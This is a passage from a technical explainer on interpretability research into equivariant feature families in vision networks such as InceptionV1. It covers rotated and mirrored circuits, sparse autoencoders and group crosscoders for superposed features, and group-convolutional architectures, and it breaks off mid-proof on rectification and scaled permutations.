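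High-low frequency detectors in mixed3a, which compare fine texture with coarse, could have acquired their orientation in two ways. The previous layer, conv2d2, might already contain oriented detectors for changes of texture, which mixed3a would only refine. Or conv2d2 might detect only how fine a texture is, and the mixed3a detectors might get their orientation from the positions at which they detect each texture.

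The weights favour the second explanation. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the strongest inputs to all these detectors fall into the same two clusters of conv2d2 neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. Each detector receives excitation from one cluster on one side and inhibition from it on the other, while the second cluster does the reverse. Simplified kernels for two of the detectors look like this:

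```
                     from fine texture    from coarse texture
fine on the left         1  0 -1              -1  0  1
                         2  0 -2              -2  0  2
                         1  0 -1              -1  0  1

fine at the top          1  2  1              -1 -2 -1
                         0  0  0               0  0  0
                        -1 -2 -1               1  2  1
```

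Both detectors use the same inputs, and rotating the upper pair of kernels 90 degrees clockwise gives the lower pair. This only works with kernels larger than 1×1. A 1×1 kernel has only one offset, so every rotated copy would have the same weights and respond identically. A 1×1 convolution therefore cannot produce oriented features from invariant ones.

To check the two clusters, the researchers applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few patterns. It produced two weighted groups of conv2d2 neurons, each with its own spatial arrangement. The researchers then showed the network single-frequency images at different rotations. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and rotation had little effect on either, as expected of the invariant inputs to such a circuit.

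InceptionV1 may make this result look cleaner than it otherwise would, because the thinning step before the 3×3 convolution in mixed3a already limits the weights to a few combinations, much as the factorization does. However, the researchers recovered similar pairs of groups from AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, some of which have no such step. They also found an exception in neuron 181 of conv2d2, which detects a contrast between textures and so already has a spatial structure. If mixed3a used that structure, the neuron's weights to one of the high-low detectors should form a solid positive stripe down the middle, but they resemble those of an ordinary fine-texture neuron.

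Reflection also produces circuits of this type. One neuron detects a human to the left of an animal, and another detects a human to the right. Earlier human detectors excite each neuron on the side where it detects the human and inhibit it on the other side. Other inputs, mainly dog detectors, have the opposite effect. Flipping one neuron's kernels left to right gives, at least roughly, the other neuron's kernels.

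### From equivariant to invariant features

Rotated copies of a feature can also be the inputs to a rotation-invariant neuron. InceptionV1 combines several green-purple contrast detectors into a centre-surround neuron with green in the middle and purple around it. At the right edge of a green disc, green is on the left and purple is on the right, so the neuron needs a positive weight there from the detector with green on the left. At the bottom edge, it needs a positive weight from the detector with green on top. The orientation of the positively weighted detector rotates with its position around the disc. A second neuron, with purple in the middle, has weights with the opposite signs.

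Olah and colleagues point out that this is the weight pattern of the high-low frequency circuit, transposed. A weight matrix has a row for each output and a column for each input. The high-low circuit has many rows, one per orientation, and two columns, for fine and coarse texture. The centre-surround circuit has two rows, for the two colour arrangements, and many columns. Transposing a matrix exchanges its rows and columns, and the symmetry survives the exchange. Taking the transpose of both sides of $B_g W A_g^{\top} = W$ gives

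$$A_g W^{\top} B_g^{\top} = W^{\top}$$

This is the same condition with the input and output transformations swapped. If $W$ turns invariant features into equivariant ones, $W^{\top}$ has the right symmetry to turn equivariant features into invariant ones. Transposing a convolution also rotates each kernel by 180 degrees, because the offset from output to input reverses. For kernels with opposite signs on opposite sides, this rotation only exchanges the two centre-surround neurons.

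InceptionV1 sometimes has the two types of circuit in succession. In one case, neurons that detect colour in general and neurons that detect black and white feed oriented detectors for colour on one side and black and white on the other. Many of these detectors then feed neurons that respond to black and white in the centre with colour around it, or the reverse. The network thus creates orientation in one layer and partly discards it in the next, and the resulting neurons detect a specific spatial layout at any orientation.

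Lines and circles follow the same rule with different templates, where a template is the one kernel from which all the others follow. A small circle detector combines the line-like complex Gabor neurons. At each point around its centre, it responds to a short edge perpendicular to the radius, as a circle's edge is. Another neuron responds to edges parallel to the radius and so detects lines that diverge from a point. Both neurons are invariant to rotation and satisfy the weight relation with the same inputs. An analyst therefore can't tell what a circuit detects from the symmetry alone and has to examine the template.

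Curve detectors form a similar pair of circuits. A circle detector combines curves that bend around the middle, while what Olah and colleagues call an evolute detector combines curves that face away from it. These circuits recur at several sizes. The weights that build a small circle in mixed3a from the small curves of conv2d2 have the same general pattern as those that build a large circle in mixed4a from the larger curves of mixed3b. Evolute detectors appear in mixed3b and, at a larger size, in mixed4a. Here $T$ changes the size of a feature and therefore its layer, so the relation compares weights in different parts of the network.

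The most elaborate circuit of this type detects dog heads. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe two mirrored pathways that run through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step. For instance, neurons that detect a head together with a neck respond to the head only on the side that matches their direction. Finally, both pathways excite neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The excitatory regions of the two inputs extend from the centre in opposite directions, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases.

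A network could reach this invariance more simply by detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had found the stricter solution, which they call "unioning over cases". The mutual inhibition makes the circuit behave somewhat like an exclusive "or", favouring either direction over a mixture of both. Some parts of heads also influence the final neurons directly, but the network still depends on the pathways to some extent. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) reports that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector made the network misclassify animals that face right. If the weights are symmetric, removing the left-facing detector should do the same for animals that face left.

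### From one equivariant family to another

When two connected layers both contain families of features, the weight between two neurons depends on how their features are related, so rotating one neuron's weights is not enough to produce another's. For example, two successive layers contain colour centre-surround detectors, and the weight between an earlier and a later detector depends on how far apart their hues are on the colour wheel. A detector in the first layer excites detectors of the same hue in the second, inhibits those of close but different hues, and has weights near zero to those of very different hues. Earlier in the network, very different hues also inhibit each other. Olah and colleagues suggest that later layers no longer need this inhibition because the network has already separated those colours.

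For curves, take four early detectors at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and four later ones at the same orientations. In a simplified version that ignores position, each early detector excites the later one with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rows correspond to later detectors and columns to early ones. Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. The weight relation for quarter turns requires this pattern because it makes the weight from early detector 1 to later detector 1 equal to the weight from early 2 to later 2, the weight from early 3 to later 1 equal to the weight from early 4 to later 2, and so on.

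Suppose a curve at 0 degrees gives the early detectors the values (3, 1, 1, 0). The first later detector receives 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the others follow in the same way. Turning the image by 90 degrees moves every early value one place along, to (0, 3, 1, 1):

| Early detectors | Later detectors before rectification | After rectification |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1, 0) | (5, 2, −1, −1) | (5, 2, 0, 0) |
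| (0, 3, 1, 1) | (−1, 5, 2, −1) | (0, 5, 2, 0) |

The later values have also moved one place along, so the second layer is equivariant. The example suggests that the inhibition serves to remove weak responses to curves in the opposite orientation. The early detector at 180 degrees responds to the curve with a value of 1, but the later one outputs zero because the strong response at 0 degrees inhibits it. InceptionV1's early and late curve detectors differ in the same way.

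If only the weight from the second early detector to the second later one is reduced from 2 to 1, the first input gives (5, 1, 0, 0) after rectification. Moving these values one place along would give (0, 5, 1, 0), but the rotated input gives (0, 2, 2, 0). The second later detector now responds too weakly to the rotated input, and its value ties with its neighbour's.

Some tests would miss the fault. A stimulus that gives the input (3, 0, 1, 0) produces (5, 0, 0, 0), and rotating it by a half turn gives the input (1, 0, 3, 0), which produces (0, 0, 5, 0). Both results match the intact circuit because the second early detector outputs 0 each time, so its altered weight has no effect. Comparing the weights directly reveals the fault.

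In InceptionV1, each entry of such a matrix is a 5×5 kernel. For detectors of the same orientation, *Zoom In* reports positive weights in the shape of the curve itself. At every point along its preferred curve, the later neuron looks for a smaller curve that runs tangent to it. Simplified to 3×3, with 1 for an excitatory weight, the kernels for two orientations are

```
bulging upward        bulging to the right
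    0 1 0                    0 1 0
    1 0 1                    0 0 1
    0 0 0                    0 1 0
```

These kernels differ number by number, but they match once the left one is rotated a quarter turn clockwise. If training had moved the weights to the next channel without rotating the kernel, the rightward detector would respond to rightward curves placed along an upward arc, where they don't join up. *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018) describes a network built to rotate the filters and reorder the incoming maps together.

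Real weights contain detail that the simplified matrix omits. If an early and a later detector have similar but not identical orientations, the positive weights between them are often stronger on the side of the curve that fits the early detector better. Early detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit the later detector along the whole curve.

In another circuit, colour-contrast detectors feed line detectors. A detector for horizontal lines receives positive weights from contrast detectors whose colour boundary runs horizontally, whatever the hues, and negative weights from those whose boundary runs vertically. Both families are equivariant to rotation, but the circuit turns inputs that are equivariant to hue into outputs that are invariant to it. The symmetry of a line partly explains this invariance. A half turn leaves a line detector unchanged but swaps the two colours of a contrast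 detector, so rotational equivariance already requires the blue-above-yellow and yellow-above-blue detectors to have the same kernel, turned by 180 degrees. It doesn't require blue-yellow and red-green contrasts to have similar weights, so training must have produced that similarity separately.

Boundary detectors in mixed3b treat high-low frequency detectors similarly. Neuron 345, which detects vertical boundaries, receives strong excitation along a vertical line from both detectors with fine texture on the left and those with fine texture on the right. An object can be on either side of its outline, so only the outline's orientation matters for detecting the boundary. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that, of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest total weights from high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries.

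### What one template explains and what it may hide

Olah and colleagues compare equivariance to an inlined function in a compiled program. Compilers sometimes inline a short function by pasting its body into every place that uses it. Someone who studies only the compiled program may analyse each copy afresh until they recognise that all the copies come from one function. Four early and four later curve detectors are connected by 16 kernels of size 5×5, which contain 400 weights. If the symmetry is exact, four of these kernels, with 100 weights, determine the rest. For two families of ten detectors, ten kernels would determine all hundred, apart from small errors because a 36-degree rotation doesn't line up with the pixel grid.

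The simplification is large enough that people can write such circuits by hand. In his 2020 talk, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-made detectors with the natural ones on artificial curves and found that they responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the templates capture how the network detects curves, but weaker evidence about the exact weights, since different weights can produce similar responses. *Zoom In* also reports that the role of many smaller weights into the curve detectors was not understood.

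The published examples also look tidier than the network as a whole. Olah and colleagues state that they chose four curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing to make the circuit as simple as possible to explain. They also chose hue detectors with a straightforward circuit, and mention others that respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights. The examples show that training can produce symmetric circuits, but not how closely a typical family follows the relation. To find out, someone would have to rotate every kernel in a family into a common orientation and measure the remaining differences.

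An analyst who misreads one curve detector and uses it as a template for the other nine will misread all ten. Relying on the template can also make the analyst miss an unusual connection, such as the altered weight in the example.

The usual way of displaying weights multiplies the weights of two steps and ignores the rectification between them, so the product can be symmetric when the computation is not. Suppose two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are mirror images, and an intermediate layer computes $x_1 - x_2$ and $2x_2$, which the output neuron adds. Without rectification, the output is $x_1 + x_2$, so both inputs have a weight of 1 and the circuit appears invariant to reflection. With rectification, the input (1, 0) gives 1, but (0, 1) gives 2, because the intermediate value of −1 becomes zero. Symmetric products are therefore evidence for an equivariant circuit, but confirming it requires a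 test on real activations.

Finally, the neuron may be the wrong unit for the template. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reanalysed InceptionV1's curves with a method that can assign several dimensions of activation to one feature. One feature stayed active for curves of every orientation and represented orientation as a position on a circle. The paper calls the separate curve neurons a "fractured view" of this circle. If so, the weight relation between the ten detectors is correct, but the detectors are samples of one continuous variable, which an analyst who lists the neurons and their kernels could miss.

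## Finding symmetric families when features are spread over several neurons

Under superposition, many features may have no neuron of their own, so a catalogue made neuron by neuron could miss them. The activations at one position form a list with one number per neuron, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with *n* neurons can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. These directions overlap slightly, so features that appear together interfere with one another.

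Suppose two neurons represent three curve features. Curve A produces the activations (1, 0), curve B produces (0, 1) and curve C produces (0.7, 0.7). A researcher who tests the neurons separately finds detectors for A and B, each with a weaker response to C, and concludes that the family is missing C. But the layer does represent C, which can be confused with the other two only when A and B appear together.

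A second problem is that some neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they carry several features and respond to seemingly unrelated things. A researcher may put such a neuron in the wrong family or in none. InceptionV1, for example, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Anthropic (2023) concluded from neurons like this one that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to study.

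### Sparse autoencoders

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation list $x$ into a longer list of feature activations, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU stands for rectification, and the directions $d_i$ together form the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

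The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds $x$, and the second is a penalty that keeps most feature activations at zero. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

In the example, the autoencoder could rebuild (0.7, 0.7) from A and B together, with a penalty of 1.4λ, or from a separate direction for C, with a penalty of about λ. The penalty therefore favours giving C its own dictionary entry. The researcher chooses λ and the dictionary size, and both affect which features appear.

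### The missing curve detectors

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1. The dictionary had twice as many features as neurons for conv2d0, four times as many for conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many for mixed3a and mixed3b. Training used 5 billion activation lists, sampled from ten positions per photograph. Most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large ones more often. In mixed3b the autoencoder covered only the 5×5 branch, whose 96 neurons include the curve detectors, so its dictionary had 768 features.

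When Gorton tested the features on drawn curves, some closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded most strongly to orientations between those that most strongly activate the known neurons. Gorton plots some of the new detectors but does not give a total, and calls the work a very early report that offers examples rather than a systematic survey.

The autoencoder also split several polysemantic neurons. It split neuron 359 of mixed3b, a double curve detector, mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose, which supports this explanation.

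Two other neurons show how such splits could change the catalogue. Neuron 44 of conv2d1, which Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorise, separated into features from several families: brightness gradients of various orientations, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters. Neuron 376 of mixed3b, which detects boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, separated into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.

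The new curve features are good evidence that the layer's activations distinguish orientations in the gaps, but weaker evidence that the network has a separate detector for each. A curve halfway between two neurons' preferred orientations partly activates both, and the penalty encourages the autoencoder to give that combination its own entry. A larger dictionary might therefore divide the circle of orientations more finely without revealing anything new in the network. Checking whether later neurons respond specifically to the new directions would help determine whether the network has separate detectors. Gorton later found many mixed3b features spread across branches, so the dictionary may also miss parts of some features. Bozoukov trained on whole layers for this reason.

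### Group crosscoders

An ordinary sparse autoencoder lists each rotated copy of a feature separately, so a researcher has to sort the copies into families. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, tried to automate the sorting. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes several sets of activations with one list of features. Researchers had introduced crosscoders to match features across layers or models, and Gorton used one to match features across transformed versions of an image.

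The transformations were 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and the reflection of each, which together form a group $G$ of 32 elements. For every training image, Gorton proceeded as follows:

1. Run all 32 versions of the image through InceptionV1 and record the activations of mixed3b.
2. Choose ten positions in the original image, with a preference for large activations, inside a circle that excludes the borders.
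3. Find the same ten points in each transformed version by reversing the transformation on the activation grid.
4. For each point, join the 32 activation lists into one long list.

Let $a(I)$ be the activations for image $I$ at such a point. The encoder receives only the activations for the untransformed image, and the decoder has to predict those for all 32 versions:

$$x_0 = a(I), \qquad x = [\,a(gI) : g \in G\,]$$

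$$f(x_0) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x_0 + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x_0) + b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x_0)\,\|W_{d,i}\|_2\Big)$$

Here $X$ is the training set and $W_{d,i}$ is the dictionary vector of feature $i$. Gorton set λ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ and trained for one pass through ImageNet. Since mixed3b has 480 neurons, each dictionary vector has 32 blocks of 480 numbers, or 15,360 in all. If a feature detects upward curves, its first block approximates the layer's response to an upward curve, and the other blocks approximate the response to the same curve after each rotation or reflection. Because the encoder uses only the original image, researchers can generate an optimised image for a feature as they would with an ordinary autoencoder.

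### Comparing features by moving blocks

The four edge neurons described earlier, with quarter turns only, illustrate how Gorton compared dictionary vectors. Ideal vectors for two of the edges would be:

| Feature | Unrotated | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge with light on the right | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 3) |
| Edge with light at the bottom | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 3) | (3, 0, 0, 0) |

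Compared directly, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, which means that they are at right angles. If the blocks of the first vector all move one place to the left and the first block goes to the end, the vectors become identical and the similarity is 1. The numbers within each block keep their order. Gorton tries every element of the group in this way and records the best match:

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g \in G}\, \cos\big(d_i,\ g(d_j)\big)$$

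Two features with a high score belong to the same family, and the element that gives the best match shows how to rotate one into the other. Unlike the search for copied neurons, this comparison works even when each feature is a mixture of many neurons.

When reflections are included, half of the vector covers the rotated images and the other half covers their flipped versions. A rotation shifts the blocks within each half. A flip should swap the halves and reverse the order of all but the first block in each, because a mirrored picture turns the opposite way. The rule in Gorton's paper reverses only one half, so applying it twice does not restore the vector, even though flipping an image twice restores the image. If the code has the same error, the scores for reflected pairs are unreliable, but comparisons by rotation alone are unaffected.

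### Curves, lines and the clusters in mixed3b

Gorton used the scores to arrange the features with UMAP, a method that places similar points close together in a few dimensions. He reduced the data first to four dimensions and then to two. The map had distinct clusters, which largely match the families that Olah and colleagues had sorted by hand. Some clusters were also ordered internally, including one that ran from angular corners to rounded divots. On a similar map of the features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b, the curve detectors formed a recognisable structure, but the boundaries between families were less clear.

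A second analysis compared the blocks within a single feature. The blocks of a curve detector match again only after 360 degrees of rotation, while those of a line detector match after 180. The program found the same distinction that researchers had previously made by rotating stimuli and looking at the responses.

The evidence comes from one layer of one network, and Gorton judged the clusters by eye. UMAP can exaggerate or hide gaps between groups, and no score measures how well the clusters agree with the hand-made families. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder is also uneven, because Gorton compared the crosscoder's features by their best match over all transformations but the autoencoder's by plain cosine similarity, which separates rotated copies. The crosscoder's clusters may therefore be clearer because of the similarity measure rather than the training.

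The method also leaves open whether the layer is equivariant. Let the layer respond to four orientations of an edge with four arbitrary lists $u_0, u_1, u_2, u_3$, which need have nothing in common. The ideal dictionary vectors for the first two orientations are then

$$(u_0, u_1, u_2, u_3) \quad\text{and}\quad (u_1, u_2, u_3, u_0)$$

The lists match perfectly after a shift, whatever they contain. A high score therefore indicates that the crosscoder has learned separate features for rotated copies of the same image content. Equivariance also requires one fixed map that turns each response into the next. The difference between curves and lines has a similar explanation, at least in part. A line turned by 180 degrees is the same picture, so even a network with random weights would respond to it identically. Running a crosscoder on an untrained InceptionV1 would show how much of the result depends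 on training, but Gorton reports no such control.

The crosscoder tested only rotation and reflection. Gorton suggests extending it to scale and hue, which would cover the colour families.

### Symmetry-aware autoencoders after 2024

A group crosscoder needs a block for every transformation, so its dictionary grows with the group. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the blocks with a learned matrix. They assume, as Lenc and Vedaldi did, that a transformation of the image has a linear effect on the activations $\psi$:

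$$\psi(gx) = \rho(g)\,\psi(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,\rho(g)\,D_i$$

The feature strengths $z_i$ stay the same when the image turns, and only the directions $D_i$ change. Erdogan and Lucic train an autoencoder whose feature activations are approximately the same for all rotated versions of an image. Separately, they train a matrix $M$ that predicts the effect of a quarter turn, so $M^2$ predicts the effect of a half turn, and so on. The table gives the proportion of variance in the rotated images' activations that the prediction explains, with and without $M$.

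| Network and images | Assuming no change | With the learned matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, drawn shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet, drawn shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 |
| ConvNeXT, galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 |
| DinoBloom, blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 |

This is more direct evidence of equivariance than Gorton's scores, because a single matrix has to work for every image. The most striking result came from the convolutional autoencoder, but Erdogan and Lucic trained it on rotated copies of its images, so the result is little evidence of naturally occurring symmetry. The ImageNet transformer had no additional training, but its activations barely changed under rotation to begin with.

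Erdogan and Lucic also trained classifiers on what each autoencoder recovered from images of four shapes. In one comparison, averaged over three networks, classifiers using the new method recognised which shapes were present with an F1 score of 0.87, against 0.82 for an ordinary autoencoder. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) For recognising a shape in a particular orientation, the scores were 0.89 and 0.81. This second comparison may favour the new method, because choosing the right power of $M$ requires knowing how far the image has turned.

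On the transformer, the equivariant autoencoders rebuilt the activations less accurately than ordinary ones but gave better classifications. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains the right features. The method also doesn't sort features into families by itself. If one photograph contains an upward curve and another a rightward curve, the dictionary may still need two directions, $D_1$ and $D_2$. To show that they are related, someone would have to check whether $M D_1$ is close to $D_2$. Erdogan and Lucic leave using $M$ to label features for future work.

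*Structuring Sparsity*, which traces InceptionV1's curve neurons to one continuous feature, takes a different approach. Its autoencoders divide the dictionary into blocks of several directions and limit how many blocks are active, but let the values within an active block vary freely. A curve of strength $s$ and orientation $\theta$ could, for example, have the two values

$$z = (s\cos\theta,\ s\sin\theta)$$

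The length of $z$ indicates how strongly the curve is present, and its angle indicates the curve's orientation. On this account, a gap in the family is only an orientation at which no neuron's response peaks. *Structuring Sparsity* also reports further Fourier modes, which go through more than one cycle as the orientation makes a full turn. A line detector's response repeats after 180 degrees, so it would need a mode with two cycles.

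In a test on artificial data that mixed single directions with circles, spheres and other surfaces, the block methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of the original components, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The data was built to satisfy the assumption behind the blocks, so the test shows that the methods work when that assumption is true, but it doesn't show whether InceptionV1 satisfies it.

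### The case for neurons as units

All these methods add a second network because neurons seem too tangled to study directly. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputed this for InceptionV1, where he and Olah had found the original example of superposition. He now thinks they misread it, because although the car feature did spread into dog neurons, no later neuron recovers it from that combination. He attributes the confusing neurons in late layers to architectural problems and weak interpretability tools. He reports that with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easily interpretable, compared with almost none before.

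Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, a catalogue made neuron by neuron is less likely to have missed whole families, and researchers could extend it to the late layers of a retrained network. The hypothesis matters less for curves, lines and colour contrasts, because these are in early layers, where most neurons already seemed interpretable. It is also compatible with a continuous curve feature, and Cammarata co-wrote *Structuring Sparsity*. Ten neurons can each mainly detect curves near one orientation and still jointly represent every orientation in between.

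The other evidence comes from language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron responded to both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, but in both cases it promoted the word "John". Likewise, a neuron in an image network could seem polysemantic if judged only by the photographs that activate it, but have a single role in the next layer. Researchers should therefore examine such a neuron's outgoing weights before excluding it from a family.

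Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise found that most neurons in one language model have a single dominant function, but they acknowledge that some are polysemantic. Even neurons with one function each may have to work together. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a language model needs per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, but a smaller share of its total. If image networks behave similarly, a complete list of what each neuron detects could still miss features that only combinations of neurons represent.

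## Learned symmetry compared with symmetry built into the architecture

InceptionV1 learned its feature families, and the matching symmetry of their weights, during training. Engineers can also build such a symmetry into the architecture by forcing some weights to be copies of others, as ordinary convolution does for shifts. Olah and colleagues note that a fully connected network trained on images learns copies of the same Gabor filters at different positions, orientations and sizes. Convolution supplies the copies at different positions, but the first layer of a well-trained convolutional network still contains copies that differ in orientation, size and hue. Such copies inspired a 2011 model that made all its Gabor filters by shifting, rotating and rescaling a single one.

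### Group convolution

Cohen and Welling's group convolution extends weight sharing from shifts to any chosen group. For one input map $x$ and one kernel $k$, ordinary convolution computes

$$y(q) = \sum_p x(p)\,k(p-q)$$

The weight between two positions depends only on the difference between them. In a group convolution, each value has a label $g$ that records its position together with its orientation, and the layer computes

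$$y(g) = \sum_h x(h)\,k(g^{-1}h)$$

The term $g^{-1}h$ is the transformation that separates the two labels. If the group contains only shifts, it equals $p - q$ and the formula is ordinary convolution. If the group also contains quarter turns, the layer stores one template and applies it in four orientations. The weight relation that holds approximately in InceptionV1 therefore holds exactly in this layer. Group convolution gives the correct rule for any group. Olah and colleagues recall that in 2012 researchers often made mistakes when they tried to work out such rules on whiteboards.

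### The kernel constraint for left-right flips

The smallest useful example has two filters, A and B, which are mirror images of each other. Here they slide over a single row of pixels and then over the same row flipped. The maps show the values after rectification:

```
                   A: -1 0 1      B: 1 0 -1
row   0 0 0 1 1      0 1 1          0 0 0
flip  1 1 0 0 0      0 0 0          1 1 0
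```

Flipping the row makes A and B exchange their maps, and each map is also reversed. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, give the general condition for this behaviour, known as the kernel constraint:

$$\tau(\psi) = P_1\,\psi\,P_0^{\top}$$

Here $\psi$ contains all the kernels of a layer, $\tau$ flips each kernel from left to right, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ reorder the input and output channels. The example has only one input channel, so $P_0$ does nothing, and $P_1$ swaps A and B. Flipping both kernels gives 1 0 −1 and −1 0 1, which is the original pair in the opposite order, so the constraint holds.

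A second layer has two neurons, C and D, that also form a mirrored pair, and four kernels connect the two layers. The constraint requires the kernel from B to D to be the mirror image of the kernel from A to C, and the kernel from A to D to be the mirror image of the kernel from B to C. Two kernels therefore determine the other two, so with 3×3 kernels, only 18 of the layer's 36 weights are free.

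Some neurons have no partner because a flip leaves their channel in place. If neither the input nor the output neuron has a partner, the kernel between them must be its own mirror image, such as −1 2 −1. A group convolutional network (GCNN) can contain neurons with and without partners. Bökman and Kahl built a version of VGG11, a smaller network than VGG19, in which every neuron has a partner. It has 4.61 million parameters, compared with 9.23 million in the ordinary version.

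### A network with 16 forced rotations

Olah and colleagues tested their catalogue of families by building rotational symmetry into a network. They trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 on ImageNet, forcing half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. In mixed3b, they found counterparts of many of InceptionV1's large rotated families, including curve detectors, boundary detectors, oriented fur detectors and divot detectors (which respond to sharp curves that stick out).

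The researchers call this a successful prediction by interpretability research. They had found the original families by inspecting neurons, and they acknowledge that researchers who work this way should worry about fooling themselves. The new network's design guaranteed 16 rotated copies of each template, so the copies themselves are not evidence. But the design did not determine what any template would detect, and training could have contradicted the researchers by filling the layer with patterns unknown from InceptionV1.

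The network's test accuracy was "abysmal", which the researchers attribute to making no effort to tune it. The experiment therefore can't show that a good classifier with the same constraint would learn these families, or that the constraint helps classification. The researchers also judged the match by eye and did not say how many large families lacked a counterpart. The result supports their descriptions of particular features better than it supports a general claim about symmetric networks.

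If an accurate network with built-in equivariance learned the same features, researchers would have much less work to do. Ordinary convolution already spares them from studying tens of thousands of shifted copies of each neuron, a problem neuroscientists face in biological vision. Olah and colleagues hope that the right equivariant architecture could simplify early vision by another factor of ten.

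### When a symmetric output does not imply symmetric layers

Suppose a network gives the same answer for every image and its mirror image. It might seem that each layer must then be equivariant, because a later layer could hardly recover a symmetry that an earlier one had lost. Bökman and Kahl show that this is not always true. Their counterexample has two inputs, one intermediate neuron and one output:

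$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(1 \cdot x_1 + 0 \cdot x_2)$$

The output is always 0, so swapping the inputs never changes it. However, the intermediate neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ before the swap and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ after it, and no fixed operation on the first value gives the second. The first layer is therefore not equivariant.

This counterexample depends on a neuron that has no effect on the output. Setting that neuron's incoming weights to zero makes both layers equivariant without changing the function. Real networks also contain such neurons, for example dead neurons, whose output is always zero.

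A more practical exception arises when features appear together with their mirror images. Bökman and Kahl imagine two classes of pictures, each with its own shape, in which every picture contains the shape facing both left and right. A network with one filter can classify them by looking only for the left-facing version of one shape. It gives the same answer for every picture in the data and its flipped copy, even though its filter is not symmetric. A layerwise equivariant network with one filter would need a symmetric filter, which matches an asymmetric shape less well. Similarly, elephant skin has folds in many directions, so a network with limited capacity may do better to detect several textures in one orientation each than one texture in every orientation.

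The same conflict appears when a small network computes $|x|$, which is unchanged when $x$ changes sign. With one intermediate neuron, the asymmetric network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is correct for positive inputs and outputs 0 for negative ones. A layerwise equivariant network of the same size can only output 0, which doubles the average error. With two neurons, a network can be both equivariant and exact, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $|x|$ and changing the sign of $x$ swaps the two neurons.

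### Why rectification favours copied neurons

A layerwise equivariant network needs, in every layer, an operation on the neurons that corresponds to transforming the image. Rectification severely restricts this operation. Let $A$ be its matrix before rectification and $B$ its matrix afterwards, both invertible. Then, for every list of values $x$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

Bökman and Kahl prove that $A$ and $B$ must be the same matrix, and that it can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. Mathematicians call this a scaled permutation. The proof has three steps:

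1. Set one neuron to −1 and the others to 0. The right side is then 0, so the corresponding column of $A$ can't contain a negative number.
2. Set the same neuron to 1 instead. The equation now says that this column of $A$ equals the same column of $B$.
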